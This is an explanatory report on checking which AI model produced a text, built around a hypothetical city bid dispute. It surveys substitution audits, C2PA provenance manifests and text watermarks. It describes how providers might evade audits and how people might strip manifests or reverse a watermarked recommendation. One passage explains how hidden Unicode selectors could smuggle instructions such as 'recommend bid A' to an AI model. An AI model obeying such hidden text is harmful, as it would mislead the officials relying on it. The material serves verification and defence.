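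Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter, but if "A" and "B" are almost equally likely to follow "I recommend bid", they can change which one ranks first.

A verifier who reruns the officer's question and gets B therefore has only weak evidence of substitution. A better test is to run the recorded question and answer through the named model and compare its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with those from the original run. Rounding changes these numbers slightly, while a different model usually changes them a lot, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

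An auditor can set the limit for flagging a substituted model by scoring honest runs. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, ran a genuine model 112 times, varying the software and numerical precision, and set the limit at the highest score, so none of the runs exceeded it. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, because at that rate 112 clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time. A city that audited 1,000 honest sessions could then wrongly accuse the provider about 26 times.

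Song instead calculates how much rounding error each operation can introduce, and checks each operation against its own recorded inputs so that errors from earlier steps don't build up. In tests on five models, this method did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of honest calculation.

Any tolerance also makes some cheating possible. A provider could ignore the parts of a long document that barely affect the output, and the effect might be no larger than rounding. Song estimates that this could save at most 34% to 55% of the computing on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens if the verifier sees only the outputs, and 19% to 37% if the provider also records one further value. Long bids could make this saving worthwhile.

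### Recording the calculation for an audit

The verifier needs a record of the original run to compare with. *TOPLOC* uses a locality-sensitive hash of the model's activations, which stays similar when the activations change slightly. An ordinary hash would change completely with the smallest rounding difference, and storing every activation would take too much space. TOPLOC's hash takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, so a two-page answer of about 1,300 tokens needs around 10 kilobytes. A verifier with the model's weights can check an answer faster than the model generated it, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must generate it one token at a time. In tests across several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and had no false positives.

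With CommitLLM, the provider commits to a trace of its calculation while serving the answer, and the customer then checks parts of that trace on an ordinary processor. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed it with the company LambdaClass, reports that tracing slows generation by 12% to 14%, not counting the time needed to build the final commitment. A routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, or less than two seconds for the officer's whole answer. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but CommitLLM works only for open-weight models.

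*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the checking further. In its test on Llama-2-7B, the provider commits to 192 tables of intermediate values and reveals only a few entries, along random paths from the answer back to the prompt. A single audit can miss cheating, so the method suits a service that is audited many times and penalized if it fails an audit.

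A provider might try to fool all of these methods by generating the answer with a cheaper model and then running the advertised model over the finished text, so that the recorded activations are genuine. Song calls this laundering. To catch it, the verifier must also check that the advertised model could have chosen each token under its sampling rule. If every token passes, Song sees no fraud, because the customer received text that the advertised model could have written.

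Rerunning a closed model is harder because, as Song notes, its customers don't have the weights, the hidden parts of the prompt or the random seed. The provider would have to give an auditor access to its systems or produce a proof.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines the two approaches. The provider publishes a hash of its full model and, with each answer, commits to the scores it gave the candidate tokens, which requires storing about a kilobyte per token. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after receiving an answer, when they demand a proof for that request, so the provider can't tell in advance which requests will be audited. If it cheated on 5% of requests, 100 random audits would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once, assuming an audit always detects cheating on the request it checks. This would deter routine substitution, but the officer's question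 would almost certainly not be among those audited.

### Recognising a model by its habits

An auditor can also test a service without the provider's help. In Bruckner's method, the auditor asks for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or the result of a coin flip. Models don't answer these questions very randomly, and each model favours different answers. In July 2026, Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, usually 30 times each, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Across all the tests, the median share of the most common answer was 71%. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

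To compare a service with the model it advertises, the auditor collects answers from both. The method then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the trusted copy of the model gives answer *i*, qᵢ is how often the tested service does, and mᵢ is the average of the two. D is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two never give the same answer. If the trusted copy answers "heads" 90% of the time and the service gives that answer 50% of the time, D is about 0.15. The auditor averages D over all the questions and rejects the service if the average is above a chosen limit.

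With all 40 combinations of question and language (about 600 queries), the method has an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning the auditor can set the limit so that the test fails 7.3% of honest services and passes 7.3% of substitutes. With eight combinations (about 120 queries), the rate is 10.6%.

How much a failed test means depends on how common cheating is. If one service in 20 substituted models, a service that failed the 600-query test would have only about a 40% chance of having done so. If one in three did, close to the rate Gao and colleagues found for Llama, the chance would be about 86%. A failed test justifies further investigation, but it is a poor basis for cancelling a contract.

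The error rates may also be too low, because Bruckner's honest trials compared two halves of the answers from one model. When different providers claimed to serve the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range expected for impostors. Some of those providers may have substituted models, while others may have used different settings. The test couldn't distinguish one company's flagship model from an open-weight Qwen model, which is suspicious but doesn't show why they are similar. The test also excludes services that always reason before answering, because the auditor can't see the model's immediate choice.

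A cheating provider could recognise the published questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit. To imitate the real model's habits on every possible question, a provider would practically have to run that model.

### Signatures and traces inside the model

The ellipse signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, needs far less data. Near the end of its calculation, a typical model scales a list of numbers to a fixed length, so every possible list lies on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse whose shape is specific to that model.

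Suppose the scaled list is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A model that doubles the first number produces (1.2, 0.8). A checker testing for this model halves the 1.2, gets a length of 1 again and accepts the output. A checker testing for a model that triples the first number would divide the 1.2 by 3 and get 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8 rather than 1, so the output fails.

Real models use thousands of dimensions, and the check needs only one generation step. In tests on four open-weight models, outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's ellipse. The check even distinguished Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it. These results are distances, not an error rate.

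Forging the signature means working out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The researchers did this for a tiny model with 64 dimensions. The time it takes grows with the sixth power of the number of dimensions, so a model with 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. The researchers could not rule out a faster method.

This check needs more than the officer's text, because someone must also have saved the model's probabilities for a large set of possible tokens, which many services don't return. The signature doesn't cover the prompt, so probabilities from an unrelated chat would also pass. Anyone who knows the ellipse well enough to check a signature could forge one, so the check needs a trusted third party.

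Liu's method, from April 2026, ties evidence from inside the model to a particular session. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to recognisable patterns. For each token, the provider hashes the 32 strongest features into a tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier then asks to see the features at random positions and scores them against 96 reference patterns from the genuine model.

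An earlier scheme, SVIP, requested evidence only after the provider had answered, so the provider could give users a cheaper model and run the real one only when a verifier asked. Liu's method requires the provider to commit to the features before it knows which ones the verifier will want to see. The provider could still run both models every time, but on the hardware tested that took 97% as long as honest service, so it would gain little.

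Liu tested the method on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and it rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the real model's features. The closest attempt on the smallest model scored 2.78 times the limit. Producing the record added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% for a single request. Liu doesn't claim that the method would catch a fully retrained substitute, or that it proves cryptographically that the features came from the answer in question.

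### Matching the check to the dispute

| Check | Closed models | Does the checker need the weights? | One past answer, or the service in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the host measures the weights | No | One answer, if someone saved the evidence |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | One answer, if the provider kept the exchange |
| Song's sampled proof | Yes | No | One answer, within the tolerances |
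| *TOPLOC* | Only if the provider admits an auditor | Yes | One answer, if the provider recorded it at the time |
| CommitLLM | No | It works only with open weights | One answer, if the provider recorded it at the time |
| *IMMACULATE* | Yes | No | The service in general |
| Single-token fingerprints | Yes, with a trusted copy to compare | No | The service in general |
| Ellipse signatures | Yes, for a trusted party | Only the last layer | One set of probabilities, without its prompt |
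| Liu's feature traces | Only if the provider publishes the feature tools | No | One session, with a statistical result |

If the officer used a closed model through the contractor's tool, the city's auditor could start with fingerprints, which cost well under a dollar in Bruckner's study. The auditor would put the same one-word questions to the tool and directly to the provider, and compare the answers. The contractor would have to remove its usual system prompt for these questions, because the prompt changes the answers. But the contractor would then know which questions were part of the test, and could send those to the right model and the bids to a cheaper one.

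Passing a fingerprint test in March would not show which model compared the bids in December. To show that, the provider would have had to save suitable evidence when it answered. If the city expects a challenge, it could run the comparison on an open-weight model and keep the weights, the session record and a TOPLOC record. An expert hired by bidder B could then check the calculation without the provider's help.

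## Carrying proof of origin inside the document

A receipt, log entry or proof is usually a separate file, so the officer can forward the model's answer without the evidence. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for putting the evidence inside the document. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest, a signed bundle of provenance data that other software can check. C2PA calls the result Content Credentials. Manifests are usually embedded in image and video files, but recent versions of the standard also cover plain text.

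### Assertions, claim and signature

Suppose the contractor's tool saves the model's answer as a PDF with a manifest. The manifest starts with assertions, which are separate statements about the file. C2PA requires at least one, which records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If a generative model produced the content, that assertion also includes a standard code for AI-generated media. The tool then writes and signs a claim that lists the assertions with a hash of each, so the signature protects every assertion.

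Another assertion, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to the file by recording a hash of the file's contents. Traditional methods listed the bytes the hash covers, which let an attacker add content outside them. If the list covered bytes 1 to 2,000, the officer could add "On reflection, choose bid A" from byte 2,001 onwards and the hash would still match. C2PA instead lists the bytes to leave out, such as the manifest itself, so an addition anywhere else changes the hash.

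The signer's certificate links the signing key to a name. To decide whether to trust the certificate, the checking software looks for its issuer on a trust list, which contains the certificate authorities the software accepts. C2PA maintains one, and an organisation can add authorities of its own.

A file can hold several manifests, which together form its history. If the officer opens the PDF in an editor that supports the standard, adds a covering paragraph and exports the result as a memo, the editor adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. The new manifest lists the original PDF as an ingredient, with the role of parent. An ingredient can also be one of several files combined into a new one, or an input to a generative model, such as a prompt.

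The history may not include every change. C2PA advises developers to create manifests only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes work and a file with fewer manifests is easier to check. If the contractor's tool let the officer edit the answer before exporting it, the tool's signature would cover the edited text, and the manager would learn about the edit only if the tool recorded it.

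### Checking the officer's memo

The officer's finished memo contains two manifests, one from the contractor's tool and one from the editor. The manager opens it in a program that runs the checks set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification:

1. It finds the active manifest, which is the most recent one. Here that is the editor's.
2. It finds the claim, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list.
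3. It checks the timestamp, if there is one, and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
4. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim.
5. It checks the manifest of the ingredient, the PDF from the contractor's tool.
6. It hashes the memo, leaving out the excluded bytes, and compares the result with the hard binding.

If all six steps succeed, the memo has not changed since the editor signed it, and the editor recorded that the officer started from a PDF signed by the contractor's tool. But the manager still can't see what that PDF contained. The tool's manifest includes only the PDF's hash, and the editor may have recorded the officer's changes only as "edited". If the officer changed "B" to "A" in the editor, every step would still succeed.

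The manager should therefore ask for the original PDF as well. The officer can't substitute a different PDF, because its hash would not match the one in the tool's manifest. With both files open, the manager can see what the officer changed.

The manager should also look at the timestamp, because software can add a manifest to a file of any age. If the officer's editor was offline when it signed the memo, other software can later add a C2PA time-stamp manifest. This manifest proves only that the memo existed by the stamped time.

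### Three methods for text

Unlike a PDF, which can hold data that the reader doesn't see, a plain text file contains only characters. C2PA extended manifests to plain text documents in version 2.3 of its specification, dated January 2026. Version 2.4 defines three methods for text. Encypher, a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, publishes free software for all three.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical files | Size added by a 5,000-byte manifest |
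|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | After the last visible character | Plain text | About 19,700 bytes |
| Comment block | In a comment or a header at the top of the file | Program code, settings files, Markdown | About 6,800 bytes, or roughly 100 for a link |
| HTML element | In the part of a web page that browsers don't display | Web pages | About 6,700 bytes, or roughly 100 for a link |

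The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which have no shape of their own. Normally, a selector follows another character and specifies a particular form of it, such as a "not equal" sign with a vertical stroke instead of a slanted one. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA's scheme assigns one selector to each value. The letter "A" in a manifest has the byte value 65 and becomes the 66th selector, because the values start at 0.

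This makes the manifest much larger. In UTF-8, the most common way to store text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If every byte value were equally common, the average selector would take (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256, or about 3.94 bytes. A 5,000-byte manifest would take up about 19,700 bytes, plus about 50 for a header and an opening marker. Adding it to a 2,000-byte memo would increase the memo's size to about 21,700 bytes without changing how it looks.

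The hidden characters take up almost no extra storage, but they can cause trouble elsewhere. The memo now has about 7,000 characters, of which 2,000 are visible. A web form with a 5,000-character limit might reject the memo without the officer being able to see why, or cut off the end, where the manifest is.

Comment blocks and HTML elements take less space because they can store the manifest as ordinary letters and digits, which makes it only about a third larger. In program code, a comment block, which the computer ignores, holds either the manifest or the address of an online copy between two fixed markers. On a web page, either one goes in an element in the page's head. Encypher's documentation recommends the address for web pages. An address keeps the file small, but the check then depends on somebody keeping the online copy available.

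The methods also tolerate different changes. The open-source library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, which implements the invisible method, removes the manifest and converts the text to one standard form before hashing it, so an "é" stored as one character gives the same hash as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The companion library *c2pa-structured-text* handles comment blocks and hashes the file's exact bytes. Saving the file with Windows line endings instead of Unix ones would change the hash, and the check would fail.

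According to the first library's documentation, the specification reserves invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible. The city could usually avoid them by sending the memo as a PDF.

### The objection from Unicode

The invisible method conflicts with Unicode's rules. A combination of a character and a selector is valid only if it appears on an official list, and the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Variation Sequences* rules out defining new combinations privately.

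Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the problem with the consortium's technical committee on 13 January in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They wrote that C2PA's scheme uses valid characters but doesn't conform to the standard, because it violates the requirements for variation sequences. They acknowledged that the section containing those requirements doesn't explicitly mention conformance. They also thought the scheme was unlikely to interfere with searching or with how software shapes text on the screen.

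The committee discussed the paper at length on 21 January, and the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record concerns about fragility, security and conformance. Members also pointed out that text with embedded metadata is structured data, not plain text. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned one member to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules.

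In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed precise definitions in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. A variation sequence would consist of one suitable character followed by one selector, and a selector anywhere else would be "misplaced". Software would display a misplaced selector as a missing character, often drawn as an empty box. In a C2PA text manifest, the first selector follows an invisible marker and the rest follow other selectors, so all would be misplaced. A program that followed the proposal could display about 5,000 boxes at the end of the officer's memo.

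Their reason was security. Invisible characters can hide information from readers, including instructions meant for an AI model. A bidder could use them to hide "recommend bid A" in a proposal that looks normal to the officer. The contractor would be wise to remove such characters from every bid, but a filter that removed them from all incoming text would also delete legitimate manifests.

On 22 April, the committee adopted formal definitions based on a revised version of the proposal. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Davis wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible, but Scherer explained that stronger drafts had not won agreement in time for the January meeting. The definitions were for Unicode 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* scheduled for 16 September 2026. The same page describes the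 wording in earlier versions as "not completely clear", which partly excuses C2PA's original design.

C2PA kept the invisible method in version 2.4. Plain-text emails and chat messages have few other places for a manifest, so dropping the method would leave them with no manifest of their own. Unicode's committee can't force C2PA to change the design, but companies that make email and office software have good reason to follow Unicode. If they start displaying or deleting misplaced selectors, the method will stop working in their products, where it is most useful.

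### Copying, retyping and screenshots

Most memos don't reach the mayor as the original file. The table shows the result each kind of handling should produce, based on how the methods work, but individual programs may behave differently.

| What the officer does | PDF with a manifest | Plain text with an invisible manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file unchanged | Valid | Valid |
| Copies all the text into an email | Missing | Valid if the email program keeps every character |
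| Copies only the opening paragraphs | Missing | Missing |
| Copies only the final paragraph | Missing | Broken if the selection includes the hidden characters |
| Edits the file in software that doesn't support C2PA | Broken or missing | Broken or missing |
| Retypes the text | Missing | Missing |
| Takes a screenshot | Missing | Missing |

Encypher says the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting, as they are designed to, but this depends on every program along the way keeping them. The city could test its own email system by sending a signed memo from one department to another and checking the signature when it arrives.

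Reformatting can break a plain-text manifest, just as it can break a provider's signature. Converting the text to a standard form handles accents, but not curly quotation marks or line breaks that an email program has inserted. Encypher's software would also report an error if the officer pasted two genuine signed answers into one memo, because the memo would contain two manifests.

A screenshot contains a picture of the words and none of the data behind them. If the officer photographed the screen with a camera that supports C2PA, the photo would have a valid manifest of its own. That manifest would be good evidence that the camera took the photo, but the page on the screen could still be fake.

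### Broken, missing and replaced manifests

A manifest is broken if the checking software finds it but a check fails. Something has changed or gone wrong since the signing, though the cause may be a line break rather than a false recommendation. If the signature is valid but the text doesn't match the hard binding, the manager knows that the memo's text differs from the text somebody signed. If the manifest is shorter than its header declares, a program may have cut off the end of the message.

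If there is no manifest, the manager learns much less. The officer may have removed it, an email program may have dropped it, or the tool may never have made one. C2PA acknowledges that platforms such as social media routinely remove or corrupt metadata. A dishonest officer would prefer a missing manifest to a broken one, because a broken one would prompt questions. The officer could remove the manifest by retyping a two-page answer in perhaps half an hour, or in seconds by pasting it through a program that discards hidden characters.

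The city can remove that advantage with a rule that a recommendation without a valid manifest doesn't count as evidence of what the model advised. The manager would then ask for the original file whether the manifest was broken or missing. Without the rule, the manager would probably accept a memo that had no manifest, since most documents don't have one.

The officer could also remove the tool's manifest, change "B" to "A", and save the text as a new document in an editor that signs it. The memo would then have a valid manifest with no trace of the earlier one, and nothing in the file can prevent this. C2PA advises developers against removing or replacing manifests, but it accepts some exceptions, such as a publisher who wants to hide how an image was taken and edited.

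C2PA allows copies of manifests to be stored in an online repository in case the originals are lost or replaced. Software finds the right copy with a soft binding, which is either a watermark in the content or a fingerprint that, like a TOPLOC hash, stays similar after small changes. In one C2PA example, a man replaces the manifest of an old video of civil unrest with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches a repository, finds the original manifest with an earlier timestamp and rejects his version.

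A similar search could expose the officer. A memo that recommends A might closely match the fingerprint of the original answer, which recommended B, because only one letter differs. The match wouldn't show which version was honest, so C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches. The search also works only if someone stored the original manifest, and storing it is optional. For a road contract, the repository would need to keep confidential details private. C2PA recommends letting creators decide which manifests the public can search.

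### What a valid manifest can leave out

The required assertions contain little information about how the model came to recommend A. A valid manifest for the contractor's PDF could identify the tool and the signer and mark the text as AI-generated, but include nothing else about the exchange, such as the officer's question, the model's exact version, the system prompt or the bids.

The C2PA standard has a place for some of this. Software can list the prompt as an ingredient that someone gave to the model. Organisations outside C2PA can also define their own assertions, so the contractor could put the provider's receipt in the manifest, where it would travel with the memo. If part of the record is confidential, software can encrypt an assertion so that only someone with the key, such as the city's auditor, can read it. A later editor can instead remove an assertion, but must record the removal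 in the new manifest. If the officer removed the prompt this way, the manager would see that it had been removed and could ask why.

Even a detailed manifest depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. Suppose the model recommended A on condition that the work could wait until May, and the manager summarises the answer in a one-page memo for the mayor, links the original as the parent and signs the result. Whether or not the summary includes the condition, the memo would pass every check and show the same history of an AI-generated answer followed by an edit.

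The second memo could mislead the mayor more than an unsigned one would. If its label shows the AI tool at the start of the history and a valid signature at the end, the mayor might conclude that the model wrote the sentence on the page. To avoid this, the city could attach the full answer, signed by the tool, and put the manager's summary in a separate file, signed by the manager, so that the mayor could compare them.

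### Software that signs text

Developers can already build tools that attach manifests to text. Encypher's free library adds and extracts manifests in four programming languages, but it doesn't sign them, so signing requires other C2PA software. The company also sells a service that manages the keys and returns signed text. WritersLogic, which makes *c2pa-structured-text*, offers free software for comment blocks. Two Rust libraries for text, one for invisible characters and one for comments, work alongside each other. The existence of these libraries doesn't mean that the officer's tool uses them.

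The largest providers don't appear to sign their models' answers, but the contractor's tool or the city's office software could attach a manifest when it exports a file. The city can find out most quickly by exporting a short test answer from each tool it uses and opening the file in a C2PA checker. The test should cover every format that staff use, because a tool that signs its PDFs may leave copied text unsigned.

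## Using a watermark in the wording

A manifest is lost when the officer retypes the model's answer or takes a screenshot of it. A watermark stays with the text, even on paper, because it is a pattern in the words themselves that a detector with the key can find. Some large providers now watermark their models' text by default, so the officer's memo may contain a watermark even if nobody in the city asked for one.

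### Green lists

The simplest scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, divides the model's vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how it steers the model's choices. In a version that makes half the vocabulary green, the software does the following for each new token:

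1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary. A different preceding token gives a different split.
2. It raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount.
3. It draws the next token at random, as usual.

Suppose "better" and "stronger" are equally likely to follow "Bid B offers", and only "stronger" is green. Raising its score by 2 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so the software picks it 88% of the time. If the model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, adding 2 to every other token's score still leaves that token above 99%. The scheme therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but it also leaves almost no trace where only one word makes sense.

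The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. In text written without the key, about half should be green. Suppose a 200-token passage from the officer's memo has 130 green tokens, where chance would give about 100. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. The passage's count is z = 30/√50, or about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 50,000 passages written without the key would score that high.

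The same share of green tokens means much more in a long text than in a short one.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens, at 65% | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.3 |
| A long paragraph | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| The full two-page answer | 1,300 | 845 | 650 | 10.8 |

About 13% of unmarked 20-token sentences would have at least 13 green tokens, so a detector provides very little evidence about a single sentence. If the officer writes "The AI recommends A" in their own words, that sentence won't contain the watermark.

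### Changing B to A

Suppose the 200-token passage ends with "I recommend bid B" and the officer changes the last letter to "A". The new token may be red where the old one was green. The change also alters the list for the next token, but no other list. At worst, two green tokens turn red, which leaves 128, and z falls to 28/√50, or about 4.0. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts needs a z of only about 2.3, so it would still find the mark even though the memo now recommends the other bid.

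The watermark would still be detectable even if the officer reversed the whole answer. Suppose "A" and "B" appear 40 times in the two pages and the officer swaps them throughout. The swap affects at most 80 of the 1,300 tokens. If all 80 had been green and turned red, z would fall from 10.8 to 6.4, still far above the threshold.

A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because one high enough to reject the altered memo would also reject many unaltered ones. The number of green tokens in genuine 200-token passages typically varies by about seven, so a change of two is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Basing each list on the four preceding tokens instead of one would also make little difference, because a single swap would then affect at most five tokens and leave z at 3.5 or higher.

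A watermark may still be detectable after someone reverses a recommendation, because designers want watermarks to survive small edits, and reversing a recommendation is a very small edit. A digital signature, by contrast, fails if anyone changes a character.

### Tournament sampling

Google has used a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, instead of raising some tokens' scores. Raschka works through a three-round example in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* and says that real systems may use 30 or more rounds. A two-round version for the road contract could work like this.

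The text so far is "Bid B offers", and the software draws four candidates for the next word: "better", "stronger", "better" again and "greater". It computes a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round, using the key, the preceding words and the candidate itself.

| Candidate | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| better | 0 | 1 |
| stronger | 1 | 1 |
| greater | 1 | 0 |

1. In round 1, "stronger" beats the first "better", and "greater" beats the second.
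2. In round 2, "stronger" beats "greater", so the software writes "stronger". If two candidates had tied, it would have chosen between them at random.

The detector computes the values for each word in the finished text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, while marked text scores higher because winning words tend to have more 1s. Raschka points out that the detector doesn't have to run the language model again, so checking takes little compute.

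With other preceding words, "better" might have had the higher values. In the configuration that Google and Anthropic are reported to use, these differences cancel out and each word wins as often as it would have without the watermark, so the watermark shouldn't push the model towards either bid. Nemecek and colleagues tested this configuration on two small open-weight models, with 500 prompts each. The watermark changed prose quality no more than a new random draw did. An AI judge rated most pairs of marked and unmarked answers as ties, and the marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% for one model and 51.5% for the other.

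If a watermark uses one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, because the same key and preceding words give the same values. An officer hoping for an unusual answer might then need more attempts. Providers can avoid this similarity by varying the random seed, so the city shouldn't count on it to discourage selective reporting.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text. The key and a few preceding words replace the usual source of random numbers, and the software adds no hidden characters or extra tokens.

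The mark now covers nearly everything a contractor could build on Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, including several from before August, and says the mark applies worldwide, including for customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings. A contractor that lowered the temperature on one of those models to get more consistent answers could lose the watermark without realising it.

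Anthropic says the mark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. This protects the officer's privacy, but an auditor can't use the mark to find the session record. A different kind of watermark can carry a short message, such as a model version or an account number. If Claude's watermark carried a receipt number, the auditor could look up the original answer and see that it recommended B.

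Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's assurance. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key, then identify the customer by finding which key matches the text. The text would look the same as text marked with a shared key. They found no evidence that Anthropic does this, but say that only an audit of its keys could show whether it does.

The watermark is weaker in text where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia Mathematica*. Only one word is right after "Principia", so there is no choice of word to carry the watermark. A comparison of bids contains many such words, including prices, dates and the names of requirements. If the model clearly prefers B, the final "B" is also one of these words, so the most important word in the memo may be unmarked.

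Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters discussed a length threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The officer's two-page answer is well above that, but the manager's summary for the mayor might not be.

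Claude can also leave its mark on other people's ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry an AI signature if staff used Claude to clean them up. How strong the mark is depends on how many words Claude chose:

- If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes for a detector to notice.
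- If it rewrites a paragraph, the mark gets stronger.
- If it translates a document, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark.

An officer could therefore write a memo in favour of bid A and ask Claude to put it into more formal language. The result could have a strong, genuine watermark even though Claude never compared the bids. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

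Dictating the recommendation would be less effective for the officer, because a model told to repeat an exact sentence has no real choice of words and would probably leave little or no watermark. In this one respect, a watermark is better evidence than a signature that covers only the answer, because the provider would sign a dictated sentence like any other.

### Other providers and access to detectors

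OpenAI took a more cautious approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

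OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines ideas from both kinds of scheme. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the method has the randomness of green lists but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. textGrain also limits how predictable the key makes the choice of words, which reduces repetition. The tradeoff is a weaker signal for the detector. OpenAI's technical report came without code, which makes independent testing difficult. *TextSeal2* (2026) therefore compares its own watermark with a version of textGrain rebuilt from the report, and warns that OpenAI's settings may differ.

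| Provider | Method | Text that carries the mark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users; elsewhere, text from customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
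| Google | SynthID-Text | Text from Gemini's consumer products | No public tool as of September 2026 |

Few people in the city's dispute could check for the watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and for some businesses that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. A newspaper covering the road contract might qualify, and so might a state regulator, but bidder B almost certainly would not. In November, Stellman wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people still couldn't test text for Claude's mark.

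OpenAI says it is keeping its detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Restricting access also helps security, since anyone who can test unlimited texts can learn from the results. But it leaves the mayor dependent on the provider, which holds the key, sets the threshold and decides who may request a check. By contrast, anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, and the provider doesn't control the result.

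The city could hold its own watermark key if it ran an open-weight model. Google has released SynthID-Text as free software, so the contractor could watermark the answers and the city's auditor could run the detector. The auditor would have to keep the key secret from the officer and trust the contractor not to misuse it.

### Error rates

Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no company had published how it calibrated the detector for its deployed watermark. In October, OpenAI reported that its detector, when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It said detection rates were substantially lower for text that allows less choice of words, such as mathematics.

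SynthID-Text did less well in tests by Nemecek and colleagues. With the same 1% target, the detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token passages from both models. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 56% of passages from one model and 59% from the other. On program code, it did barely better than chance. The models and texts differed from those in the textGrain tests, so these figures don't show that textGrain is better. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average of the values, while Google's software includes a trained detector that might find the mark more often.

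Suppose the mayor thinks it equally likely that a watermarked model or a person working without AI wrote a passage. The published rates would change that estimate as follows.

| Watermark and length | Marks found | Chance the model wrote it, if the detector finds a mark | Chance the model wrote it, if the detector finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 200 tokens | 80% | 99% | 17% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens | 95% | 99% | 5% |
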